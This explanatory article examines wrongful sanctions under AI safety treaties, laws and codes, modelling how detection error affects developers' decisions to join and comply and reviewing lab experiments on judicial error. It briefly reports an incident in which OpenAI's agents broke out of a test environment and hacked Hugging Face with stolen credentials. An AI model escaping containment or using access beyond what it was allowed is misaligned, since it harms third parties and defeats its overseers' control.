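# Wrongful sanctions under AI safety agreements: detection error, appeals and penalties

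## What is a wrongful sanction under an AI safety agreement?

An AI safety agreement is a treaty, law or code that sets safety rules for AI developers, or for the states that host them, and sanctions for breaking those rules. The rules may cap the computing power used to train a model, require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or oblige a company to follow a safety plan that it wrote itself. Verifiers check compliance through inspections, measurements and records, and they can make two kinds of error. They can miss a real breach, called a missed violation (a false negative, or type II error), or find a violation by a party that complied, called a wrongful finding (a false positive, or type I error). A wrongful sanction is a penalty based on a wrongful finding.

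A wrongful sanction harms more than the party it penalizes. A developer that expects to be punished even when it complies has less reason to sign the agreement and, once it has signed, less reason to comply.

### Three kinds of agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three components of an international AI agreement: rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms for checking compliance. Domestic laws and voluntary codes need much the same parts, but they differ from treaties, and from each other, in whom the rules bind and who bears the penalty for a breach.

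*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip) and makes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP subject to approval and monitoring. As a treaty, it would bind states. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and pressure on a state that broke the terms could include economic sanctions and visa bans. But the organisation that trains the model may well be a private company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by letting the party that has to prove its compliance be a government, which in turn constrains the companies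 on its territory.

A treaty can punish a state for what a company did. Whether that is wrongful depends on what the state promised. If it promised that no forbidden run would take place on its soil, a secret run by one of its companies is a breach even if the government knew nothing. If it promised only to make reasonable efforts, a finding against a diligent government is wrongful. An embargo on chips would also hurt every developer in the country, including those that kept the rules. Their loss may feel no different to them from a wrongful sanction, but it falls outside the definition because nobody has made a finding against them.

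A law binds companies directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A developer that breaks the law pays the penalty itself. Developers are also liable under older laws not written for AI. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under state rules on unfair business practices and public nuisance (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The suit concerns an incident in July, when the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

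A voluntary code binds only those who sign it. Its sanctions take away things that members value, such as membership, a certificate or a good name. Every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management, but Lawfare notes that it has no statutory authority, no mandatory membership and no government oversight. By contrast, FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, writes binding rules under government supervision. A company that thinks a voluntary code has sanctioned it unfairly can leave the code, whereas it can escape a law only by leaving the market.

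Codes and laws can overlap. Under SB 53, for example, a developer chooses its own safety plan, much as it would under a code, and the state then makes the plan binding.

### An invented case

Larch is an invented AI developer that has joined an invented agreement. Membership gives Larch access to the markets of the participating countries. In return, it must declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP before the run starts and accept power meters in its data centres. An inspectorate investigates possible violations, a panel decides each case, and a board hears appeals.

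One spring Larch spends three weeks running an existing model over a huge archive of documents for a customer. This is inference, the use of a finished model, and the declaration rule does not cover it. The meters record a heavy, steady load. The inspectorate's software classifies the load as a training run, finds no matching declaration and raises an alarm.

The software's mistake is plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that classifying chips' activity from their power consumption is likely difficult. Its main worry is that a state could disguise training as something harmless, but if power readings can't reliably distinguish the two, harmless work can also be mistaken for training.

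The inspectorate opens an inquiry and asks for the job logs on day 45. Larch kept them for the 30 days that the agreement requires, but has since deleted them, as its contract with the customer required. It can offer only the contract and the word of its engineers. The inspectorate orders the data centre to stand idle as an interim measure, a temporary restriction that applies until the case is decided. Two months later the panel finds it more likely than not that Larch carried out an undeclared training run. That meets the panel's standard of proof, the strength of evidence it requires to find a violation. The finding is wrongful, although every official involved acted in good faith.

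The sanction is a fine of $50 million and a six-month ban on large training runs. The panel publishes its decision and two customers leave. Larch appeals. Under this agreement an appeal has no suspensive effect, so the sanction applies while the appeal is pending. After four months the customer agrees to show the board its own copy of the results. The board reruns a sample on Larch's model, gets matching output, cancels the finding and returns the fine.

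A treaty would have made Larch's home state the accused, and Larch might have had no right to appeal. The heaviest penalty under a voluntary code would probably have been expulsion.

### Four outcomes and two probabilities

A developer either keeps the rules or breaks them, and it either suffers a sanction or does not.

| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest developer | Wrongful sanction (probability p_h) | Correct clearance (1 − p_h) |
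| Cheating developer | Deserved sanction (p_c) | Missed violation (1 − p_c) |

Here p_h is the probability that an honest developer is sanctioned, and p_c is the probability that a cheating one is. The online essay *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma* builds a model on the same two probabilities, using illustrative rather than measured values of 0.06 for p_h and 0.50 for p_c.

The term p_h is the chance that an honest developer is sanctioned, not the share of sanctioned developers who are innocent. That share also depends on how many developers cheat. Under the essay's values, an honest developer has a 6% chance of being sanctioned and a cheat has a 50% chance. If 90 of 100 developers are honest and 10 cheat, then on average 5.4 honest developers and 5 cheats are sanctioned, so slightly more than half of those sanctioned are innocent. If half of the 100 cheated, the innocent share would fall to about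 11%.

p_h describes the error rate of the whole procedure, not just the false alarm rate of a sensor. Suppose that the power meters raise a false alarm against one honest developer in five each year, and that the inquiry and the panel together clear nine out of ten of those. Then p_h is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% a year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful sanction in ten years is about 18%. A sanction that took effect before an appeal cancelled it, like Larch's, still counts.

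### Where wrongful findings come from

Larch was the victim of a faulty measurement. Power readings can be wrong, and a subtler error can arise when a verifier reruns part of a declared computation to check the result. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips that split work do not always add in the same order. Baker and colleagues list this among several reasons an honest rerun may fail to match, along with differences in rounding procedure and, very rarely, hardware faults. A verifier that expected an exact match would mistake the discrepancy for a false declaration.

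A sanction can be wrongful because a real violation was attributed to the wrong developer. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent got in partly with stolen credentials in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. But if one developer's agent used another developer's stolen credentials to start a large training run in a rented data centre, the violation would be real and the account records would point to the developer whose credentials were stolen.

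An unclear rule can lead to a wrongful finding even when everybody agrees about what happened. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign that the company had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model with high cyber risk also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. According to Nolan, the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and conceded that it has no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read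 the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

A finding against OpenAI would be wrongful if its reading is right, while letting the matter drop would miss a violation if the Midas Project's is. If the text allows both readings, it is hard to say that OpenAI was honest or dishonest until somebody with authority settles what the rule means. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune, describes a later accusation that raises the same problem, because it depends on which of two OpenAI frameworks governs the company's risk assessments. OpenAI disputes that accusation too. More specific rules would help, but *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on AI regulation, notes that although they give more certainty than broad principles, they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

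The last source is bad faith, where the accuser knows that the charge is false or does not care. The nearest AI example comes from government procurement, so it is only an analogy. In early 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the judge also found that the department had misunderstood how the technology works and that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if given the chance, so the case involved error as well as bad faith.

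The case is far from settled. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute, rejecting Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments. Anthropic has challenged that decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Under a treaty, a rival state could similarly demand an inspection on invented grounds, hoping to stop a competitor's work for a few weeks.

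### What counts as a sanction

The fine can be the smallest part of a penalty. California's suit against OpenAI asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If 80 of these each counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the fines would total $400,000, though a court might count quite differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how it works, either of which could cost far more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

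Losing market access can be worse. The designation that the California judge struck down had required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. That threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the restrictions under the other statute remain in force during the litigation. A developer that loses a licence or a place on an approved list is in much the same position.

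An order to halt work can also act as a sanction. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that powers chips off wherever the checks cannot give assurance and, as a last resort, shuts down the whole facility. Baker and colleagues include a precautionary pause among the possible responses to an ambiguous result, and warn of its high economic cost. Neither step requires a finding of guilt, and lawyers would not call either one a penalty. But an honest developer loses just as much money from an idle data centre whatever the order is called, and its competitors keep training in the meantime.

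Reputational damage can begin even earlier. The national press reported the Midas Project's first accusation while the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Customers and investors may act on such a report long before any panel meets, and they may not hear of a later acquittal.

A developer deciding whether to join has to weigh all of this together. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* therefore treats the sanction as a single "fine-equivalent loss", which includes the loss of a licence or market access as well as money paid. If only the fine counted, Larch would have lost nothing, because the board refunded the $50 million.

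## How does the risk of wrongful sanction change the decision to join and to comply?

A developer considering an agreement like Larch's has three options: join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. The essay that supplied the illustrative values of p_h and p_c above compares the three algebraically. Its author disclaims formal training in game theory, but the algebra is short and simple enough to check by hand, and economists who study courts and doping tests have reached similar results by other methods.

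### What each option is worth

Let V be the value of membership, which for Larch is mainly access to the participating countries' markets. Let C be the cost of following the rules: the power meters, the paperwork, the training runs that Larch gives up. F is the total loss from a sanction. An honest developer suffers this loss with probability p_h, so honest membership is worth, on average,

V − C − p_h·F

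A cheat keeps the value of membership and saves C. It also makes an additional gain G from breaking the rules, perhaps a stronger model than its rivals have, and spends H on hiding what it did. It suffers the sanction with probability p_c, so cheating is worth

V + G − H − p_c·F

V measures how much better off a member is than an outsider, before costs and sanctions, so staying outside counts as 0 even if outsiders still earn money. V is small where outsiders can keep training and selling as before, and large where the coalition refuses to sell them chips. Under a domestic law, a developer can stay outside only by leaving the market, so V is close to the value of its whole business there.

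Honest membership has to be worth more than both alternatives. The joining condition compares it with staying outside:

V − C − p_h·F > 0

The compliance condition compares it with cheating. V drops out, because the honest member and the cheat both have it, which leaves

(p_c − p_h)·F > G + C − H

The left-hand side is the extra punishment a cheat can expect, beyond what it would have risked by being honest, and the right-hand side is the net gain from cheating. A higher p_h lowers the left-hand side of both conditions.

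### A floor and a ceiling for the penalty

Solving the compliance condition for F gives a floor, the smallest penalty that deters cheating:

F > (G + C − H) / (p_c − p_h)

This holds only if p_c is larger than p_h. If cheats were no likelier than honest developers to suffer a sanction, no penalty could deter them. Solving the joining condition gives a ceiling, the largest penalty that an honest developer will accept:

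F < (V − C) / p_h

A workable penalty lies between the floor and the ceiling. All values in the essay's example are illustrative. V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, all on one scale, such as billions of euros in present value, while p_c is 0.50 and p_h is 0.06. The net gain from cheating is 0.45, and dividing it by the difference between the two probabilities, 0.44, gives a floor of 1.02. Honest membership is worth 0.28 before any sanction, and dividing that by p_h gives a ceiling of 4.67.

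If the negotiators pick a penalty of 2, honest membership is worth 0.16 and cheating −0.27, so the developer joins and complies. With a penalty of 0.9, honest membership is worth about 0.23 and cheating 0.28, so the developer joins and cheats. With a penalty of 5, honest membership is worth −0.02 and cheating far less, so the developer stays outside.

### Where the range vanishes

As p_h rises, the floor goes up and the ceiling comes down. The other values in this table are those of the example.

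| p_h | Floor: smallest penalty that deters cheating | Ceiling: largest penalty that honest developers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 14.00 |
| 0.06 | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 2.80 |
| 0.15 | 1.29 | 1.87 |
| 0.19 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.12 |

The ceiling moves much faster than the floor. The essay stops at the two limits, but it takes only one more step to find where they meet. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

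p_h·(G + C − H) = (p_c − p_h)·(V − C)

Collecting the terms in p_h, the two C's on the left cancel, and the range vanishes once p_h reaches

p_c·(V − C) / (V + G − H)

In the example, the highest chance of wrongful sanction at which any penalty can work is 0.50 × 0.28 / 0.73, or about 0.19. For any penalty to work, a cheat must therefore be at least 2.6 times as likely to be sanctioned as an honest developer. At this limit the penalty floor and ceiling both equal 1.46, so a penalty of 1.46 tolerates the most error.

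Beyond that point, for example with p_h at 0.25 and a penalty of 1.3, honest membership is worth about −0.05 but cheating is still worth 0.08, so only a developer that plans to cheat would join.

How strict a limit of 0.19 is depends on the period the probabilities cover. The previous section's example had a 2% chance of a wrongful sanction each year, which compounds to about 18% over ten years. If p_c were 0.50 over the same ten years, and a developer could suffer the sanction only once, the penalty would have to lie between 1.42 and 1.53, so even a 2% annual error rate would leave almost no room in setting it. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a cheat every year, the same 2% would hardly matter.

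The limit also depends on V. If membership were worth 5 instead of 0.48, as it might be if staying out meant leaving a large market, the ceiling at the original p_h would be 80 and the range would not disappear until p_h reached about 0.46. Wrongful sanctions therefore deter joining mainly under treaties and voluntary codes. The compliance condition doesn't contain V, so wrongful sanctions weaken compliance under a domestic law just as much as under a treaty.

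### How many others must join

An agreement that binds only a few developers is worth little to its members. The essay represents this by letting V grow with coverage, c, the share of relevant frontier AI capacity that is both inside the agreement and credibly verified:

V = V₀ + ΔV·c

V₀ is what membership would be worth with no coverage at all, and ΔV is what full coverage adds. The example sets V₀ at 0, ΔV at 0.80 and c at 0.60, which gives the V of 0.48 used above. Putting this into the joining condition and solving for c gives the coverage at which honest membership breaks even:

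c* = (C + p_h·F − V₀) / ΔV

With a penalty of 1.46, honest developers will join only if they expect more than 36% of frontier capacity to be inside the agreement (c* = 0.36). Without wrongful sanctions the threshold would be 25%, and each percentage point added to p_h raises it by about 1.8 percentage points.

The threshold matters most when membership is fragile. Suppose three of five equal-sized developers are members, so coverage is 60%. If one leaves after a wrongful sanction, coverage drops to 40% and V to 0.32. With a penalty of 1.46, the two remaining members still gain about 0.03 each by staying, so they stay. With a penalty of 2.19, they would each lose about 0.01 by staying, so they would leave too, even though neither had faced a tribunal.

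The straight line is a simplifying assumption that makes each unit of capacity equally valuable to the members. In fact, the absence of one leading developer might ruin an agreement that a dozen small developers could leave without much harm.

### Why the two errors are not equally harmful

In 1986 the economist Ivan Png showed that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the argument for a person who can gain g from a crime that carries a fine f. A court fines the innocent with probability ε₁ and lets the guilty go with probability ε₂. If the person cares only about average payoffs, he or she obeys the law when

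f/g > 1 / (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)

Only the sum of the two errors matters, so exchanging one for an equal amount of the other changes nothing. A wrongful acquittal raises the expected payoff from crime by as much as a wrongful conviction lowers the expected payoff from innocence. The compliance condition has the same structure, with ε₁ as p_h, 1 − ε₂ as p_c, and the bracket as p_c − p_h.

Png's result holds for somebody who is already subject to the law. The symmetry does not extend to the decision to join, because p_h enters the joining condition and p_c does not. Suppose that a change in the inspectors' methods reduces accuracy by five percentage points. If they miss more violations, p_c falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the workable range becomes 1.15 to 4.67. If they make more wrongful findings, p_h rises from 0.06 to 0.11, and the range becomes 1.15 to 2.55. The floor is the same in both cases, but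 the increase in wrongful findings also lowers the ceiling by almost half.

According to Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Png argued that errors in judging a motorcyclist's care act as "a tax on entering into the activity". Rizzolli and Stanca credit Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell with a more general version, in which judicial errors discourage people from socially desirable activities. Someone who gives up motorcycling causes no motorcycle accidents, but a developer that stays outside an AI treaty or code may go on building the same systems with nobody checking them.

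Wrongful sanctions are not the weakest point of every agreement. In the essay's example, with the penalty at 1.46, honest membership beats both cheating and staying outside by 0.192. Raising p_h by half reduces that lead to 0.149, while halving p_c turns it into a deficit of 0.173 against cheating. Halving p_c has the larger effect because it is a change of 25 percentage points, compared with only 3 for p_h. Adding 25 points to p_h would produce a deficit of 0.173 against both cheating and staying outside. Whether wrongful sanctions or missed cheating deserves more attention therefore depends on how large each error could plausibly become.

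### When somebody else broke the rules

Lando objects that the traditional argument treats two kinds of mistake as one. A court may be wrong about what the defendant did, or it may correctly find that somebody broke the law but blame the wrong person. In his speeding example, if the radar misreads a legal speed, a careful driver risks a fine for speeding, and Png's logic applies. If the police misread number plates, a driver can be fined for another person's speeding whether or not he or she was also speeding. That risk lowers the payoffs from obeying and disobeying by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them.

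To put this into the model, let q be the probability of a sanction for another developer's violation. Honest membership is now worth V − C − (p_h + q)·F, and cheating is worth V + G − H − (p_c + q)·F. In the compliance condition q cancels, and the floor stays at 1.02. The joining condition has no such cancellation, because an outsider does not run the risk. Its ceiling becomes

F < (V − C) / (p_h + q)

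The ceiling falls from 4.67 to 2.55 when q is 0.05. Lando's objection therefore holds for compliance, but mistaken identity discourages joining exactly as much as any other wrongful sanction.

One version of the objection would also apply to the joining condition. If a developer faces the same risk outside the agreement, that risk affects neither the decision to join nor the decision to comply. The US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, for example, did not depend on membership in any agreement. Where a hostile government can act like that against members and outsiders alike, the danger is no reason to stay out of an agreement, and an agreement with a fair tribunal might reduce it.

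The cancellation in the compliance condition also depends on the two sanctions adding up. Fines do, but a developer can lose its licence only once. If a sanction can be imposed only once and the two risks are independent, the difference between the cheat's and the honest developer's chances of being sanctioned is multiplied by 1 − q. With q at 0.05, the floor would rise slightly, from 1.02 to 1.08.

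Lando considers several such indirect effects and expects them to be minor, mostly because wrongful convictions are rare and many people share the risk. With a murder rate of 5 per 100,000 people, even a court that convicted at random would give each person only about a 5 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful conviction. Frontier AI has far fewer suspects. If one of five members breaks the rules in some year, and the inspectorate has a 10% chance of blaming one of the other four, each of those four runs a 2.5% risk, 500 times as high.

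One of the indirect effects Lando describes deserves more weight here than he gives it. An investigation usually ends when the authorities believe they have found the culprit, so a wrongful finding can shield the real one. Lando acknowledges that this matters more when an offender tries to frame somebody. A developer that could make its forbidden run look like a rival's, for instance by using stolen credentials, would both lower its own p_c and raise the rival's p_h.

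### Keeping a safe distance from the rule

Lando's other qualification concerns developers that can choose how carefully to comply. The model allows only two kinds of conduct inside the agreement, but a driver can choose any speed, and one who distrusts the radar may drive well below the limit. Lando, drawing on earlier work by Shavell and by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, reports that moderate uncertainty tends to produce this kind of over-compliance. Very high uncertainty can have the opposite effect, because slowing down does not reduce the risk of a penalty if the driver cannot influence the reading.

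Larch could have kept its logs for longer than 30 days and declared its large inference jobs along with its training runs. If such precautions cost 0.05 and lowered p_h from 0.06 to 0.02, a developer in the example facing a penalty of 1.46 would save about 0.058 in expected sanctions, slightly more than the precautions cost. Honest membership would then be worth 0.201 instead of 0.192. It would be worth 0.28 if inspectors made no mistakes, so the precautions recover about a tenth of the loss.

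Whether this is good for safety depends on what the developer does to protect itself. Keeping longer logs helps inspectors, but a laboratory that shelves harmless research because it might look like a forbidden run loses that research without improving safety. Precautions also help only if they affect the finding, and a careful developer can't correct an inspector's faulty meter.

### Developers that dislike risk

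The argument so far applies to a developer who cares only about average outcomes. Rizzolli and Stanca show that Png's equality fails for people who dislike risk, because a loss hurts more when a person has less to begin with. A guilty person already has the gain from the crime when the fine arrives, while an innocent person does not. A wrongful fine therefore reduces well-being more than a wrongful acquittal raises it, so wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. They add that people may also feel losses more strongly than gains, or object to wrongful punishment as such. Laboratory experiments, covered in the next section, have tested these predictions.

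Risk aversion affects the decision to join even if every developer is honest. Suppose a developer has other assets worth 2 on the example's scale, and its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a standard way to represent risk aversion. Honest membership leaves it with 2.28 if it is not penalized and 0.82 after a penalty of 1.46. It will refuse to join once p_h passes about 0.13, whereas a developer that cares only about average outcomes would refuse only above 0.19. Negotiators could raise the risk-averse developer's limit somewhat by setting a smaller penalty, but no penalty would work for this developer beyond a p_h of about 0.16.

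A developer like this is also easily deterred from cheating, because a cheat faces an even chance of a heavy loss. In this example, risk aversion makes a developer more likely to comply but less likely to join. A large company with many products may come close to caring only about the average outcome, but a small laboratory that one sanction could bankrupt probably does not.

### Whether a test can sort honest developers from cheats

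The model takes p_h and p_c as given, although regulators can choose their tests and the rewards attached to them. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that can test an AI model only from the outside can exclude every violator and still attract every compliant provider. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence that brings in revenue depending on how the AI model performs in tests. The scheme must ensure that no violator can expect to recover its fee (which they call obedience) and that every compliant provider can find a licence it expects to profit from (feasibility).

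They prove that both are achievable only if the set of test results that count as violations is closed and convex. Convexity, the more demanding condition, means that if two patterns of results count as violations, any mixture of them must count too. Otherwise a provider with two bad models could switch between them at random and produce results that matched neither forbidden pattern. In a simulated example with three forbidden patterns, a regulator that compared the evidence with each pattern separately licensed a provider that mixed all three equally. A regulator that also treated the mixtures as forbidden kept that provider out.

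Declaring the mixtures acceptable would not solve the problem, because an honest provider whose results looked like such a mixture could get a worthwhile licence only if violators could get one too. Rules of this sort force a choice between wrongful exclusions and missed violations, and collecting more test data does not remove it. Many familiar requirements, including a minimum level of accuracy, do not force this choice. The theorem covers rules about test results, not limits on training compute or duties to follow a safety plan.

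Where the condition holds, the scheme can tolerate a lot of error. In the simplest case, with one kind of violator and providers that care only about average revenue, the best licence pays the maximum revenue after a pass and nothing after a failure. One experiment uses a fee of 15 and a maximum revenue of 250, so a violator breaks even if it passes 6% of the time. A compliant provider that passed only 10% of the time would expect revenue of 25, so it would still pay the fee.

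This result differs from the example above, where an error rate of 0.19 made the agreement fail, because the conditions set by Singh and colleagues include the entry fee but no cost of making a model compliant and no private gain from breaking the rules. If C is zero and the gain G equals the cost of hiding, H, the vanishing point p_c·(V − C)/(V + G − H) becomes p_c. Any test that fails cheats more often than honest developers is then good enough. The profit from cheating and the cost of honesty together make wrongful sanctions so harmful to an agreement.

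### An agreement between two states

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) finds a similar pair of limits for a treaty in which two governments pause frontier AI development. The paper varies the intensity of monitoring, measured as the monthly rate at which a secret advance would produce a finding. In its illustrative payoffs, a government gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. If the other government discovers the advance in time, it resumes development, and the resulting race is the punishment.

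At the start of the pause, a government has twelve months to detect and answer a secret advance. To deter violations, monitoring must then produce at least 0.0319 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a violator within the year. Neither government will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which caps the rate at 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible at rates between those two figures. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program would catch up sooner and sooner. The required rate therefore rises, and it passes the cap after 18.9 months.

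The upper limit in Gan's model resembles the ceiling in the fine model, but it comes from the cost of monitoring. Every finding in his model is true, though he notes that false findings could make agreement harder.

A rough extension suggests the size of this effect. Suppose each complying government has a probability x of a false finding that ends the pause and restarts the race. Complying is then worth less, so deterrence needs more monitoring, but both sides will accept less of it. With x at 5%, the workable range of monitoring shrinks from 0.0319–0.0556 to 0.0362–0.0501 findings a month. At 10% it is 0.0407–0.0450, and at about 12% it disappears, even at the start of the pause. These figures hold x fixed as monitoring increases. If more monitoring also produced more false alarms, the range would disappear sooner.

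Here a wrongful sanction also hurts the government that imposes it. When the race resumes after a false alarm, both sides' payoffs fall from 2.5 to 1.0, even though neither broke the agreement.

### Athletes and AI developers who stay away

Doping control poses the same problem, because athletes can cheat and can also decline to compete. In *The Economics of Doping*, Berentsen (2002) models two athletes of unequal ability who face a test that sometimes flags clean athletes. Under the Olympic rules of the time, an athlete who tested positive was disqualified and received a further penalty that did not depend on the race result. Berentsen shows that such rules cannot always both deter doping and keep athletes willing to compete, but that a scheme with different penalties for winners and losers can.

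A uniform penalty can fail when the parties differ. If the AI example also includes a small developer for which honest membership is worth only 0.05 before sanctions, the highest penalty that developer would accept is 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. This is below the 1.02 needed to deter the larger developer, so any single penalty will either fail to deter the larger developer or keep the small one out, and may do both. A later section covers how to fit penalties to different parties.

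Harsher penalties can also reduce entry without improving compliance. Hirschmann (2017), in *May Increasing Doping Sanctions Discourage Entry to the Competition?*, considers an increase in low sanctions that is too small to prevent a certain level of doping. Every athlete's payoff falls, and fewer choose to compete. The fine model gives the same result when the penalty is below its floor. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves cheating more attractive than honesty, but lowers the value of cheating from 0.48 to 0.28 and the value of honest membership from 0.25 to 0.23.

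A developer's refusal to join an agreement does not always harm society. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a race in which developers copy whichever strategies succeed. Unsafe development is faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers may promise to act safely or refuse to promise, and only those that break a promise are punished. If unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development is better for everybody when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without prompting. Between those values, they are tempted to take risks that leave the group worse off.

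Voluntary commitments did well across the whole range of risk in these simulations. When the risk was low, most developers openly declined to commit and nobody punished them. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that committed and punished cheats came to dominate. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by much the same group, found that punishing all unsafe development could suppress useful innovation at low risk, but rewarding safe developers did not. Rewards also help in the fine model, where a bonus that only honest members receive widens the workable range by raising the ceiling and lowering the floor. If cheats can collect the bonus too, the ceiling still rises but the floor does not change.

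The commitment model leaves out wrongful sanctions, so it makes commitment look more attractive than it would be with them. In the model, punishment slows a developer down. If it sometimes slowed developers that had kept their promise, but never those that had made no promise, refusing to commit would become more attractive at every level of risk. In the middle range of risk, this would draw developers away from the commitments that the group needs.

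The fine model assumes that the enforcer's behaviour is fixed, so p_h and p_c stay the same however developers behave. *Doping, the inspection game, and bayesian enforcement* (2014) drops that assumption and studies an enforcer who wants to make correct decisions and knows that the tests are imperfect. Total deterrence then becomes impossible, and a heavier punishment does not increase compliance. If every athlete complied, a sensible enforcer would dismiss every positive test as a false alarm, and once athletes realised this, some would start to cheat. An AI inspectorate that came to trust its members would face the same problem, because its p_c would fall along with its p_h.

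## Do people cooperate less when honest conduct is punished by mistake?

In the model of fines, a developer weighs gains against losses. Real people might resent an undeserved fine more than its size warrants, or ignore a small risk of one. Crime statistics can't show whether they do because, as Rizzolli and Stanca point out, convictions can rise through more crime, more convictions of innocent people or fewer mistaken acquittals. Economists have therefore run laboratory experiments, in which they can set both error rates.

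### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014; journal version 2016) reports one with 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen. The students played in groups of five. Each received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot gave each member 0.3 points, or 1.5 points for the whole group. If everybody contributed everything, each finished with 30 points, and if nobody contributed, each kept 20. But whatever the others did, a student earned more by contributing less. A developer that gives up a risky training run faces a similar problem, since it bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with everyone.

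Without sanctions, students contributed about a quarter of their points on average. A computer then fined them for each point they kept. With a fine of 0.8 per point, contributions rose to 86%. This fine made contributing profitable, because a student gave up only 0.7 on each point contributed. A fine of 0.6 was too low to make contributing profitable, but contributions still roughly doubled.

### Wrongful fines and missed violations

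Next, the computer sometimes set the wrong fine. Under one set of rules it could charge a student the maximum, and under the other it could charge nothing, regardless of how much the student had contributed. The chance of an error was 25% for some students and 50% for the rest, and every student made a decision under each set of rules.

Contributions fell by 23% to 42%. Wrongful fines and missed violations did about equal damage, as Png's symmetry result predicts. The exception was the heavier fine with 50% errors, where students contributed 1.7 points less under wrongful fines than under missed violations. No group repeated the error-free round as a control, so some of the drop may be the usual decline as such games go on, though the researchers doubt this explains much.

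With a 25% error rate, even the heavier fine no longer makes contributing profitable, because contributing a point saves a student only 0.6 in expected fines and still costs 0.7. The students kept contributing a good deal, though purely selfish ones would have stopped. Errors also reduced contributions under the lighter fine, which had never made contributing profitable. The fines evidently encouraged cooperation beyond their effect on earnings, and errors weakened that encouragement too. Errors also made the fines poor value. In seven of the eight combinations of fine, error rate and error type, students earned significantly less than in the first round of the game, which had no fines.

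The students then stated how many points they would pay to have one kind of error instead of the other. They preferred missed violations, as they would if they cared only about their income. With a maximum fine of 16 points and an error rate of 50%, switching from wrongful fines to missed violations lowers the average fine from 8 points to 0 for a student who contributes everything, and from 16 to 8 for one who contributes nothing. Students offered an average of 5.5 points for this 8-point gain. With an error rate of 25%, they offered 4.6 points, compared with a predicted 4. Students did not offer significantly more than the income at stake in any treatment.

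The equal damage to contributions matches the compliance condition of the fine model, and the preference for missed violations matches the joining condition.

Rizzolli and Stanca did find a difference between the two errors in a theft game with 192 students in Milan. In the basic version, a student has €10 and can take another €10 from an anonymous partner. A thief keeps the money but pays a €10 fine, so theft earns nothing when there are no errors, yet 29% of students stole. In a first study, 48 students each made decisions under every set of rules. When a thief had a 50% chance of escaping the fine, 81% stole. When an honest student had a 50% chance of being fined and a thief always paid, 87% stole.

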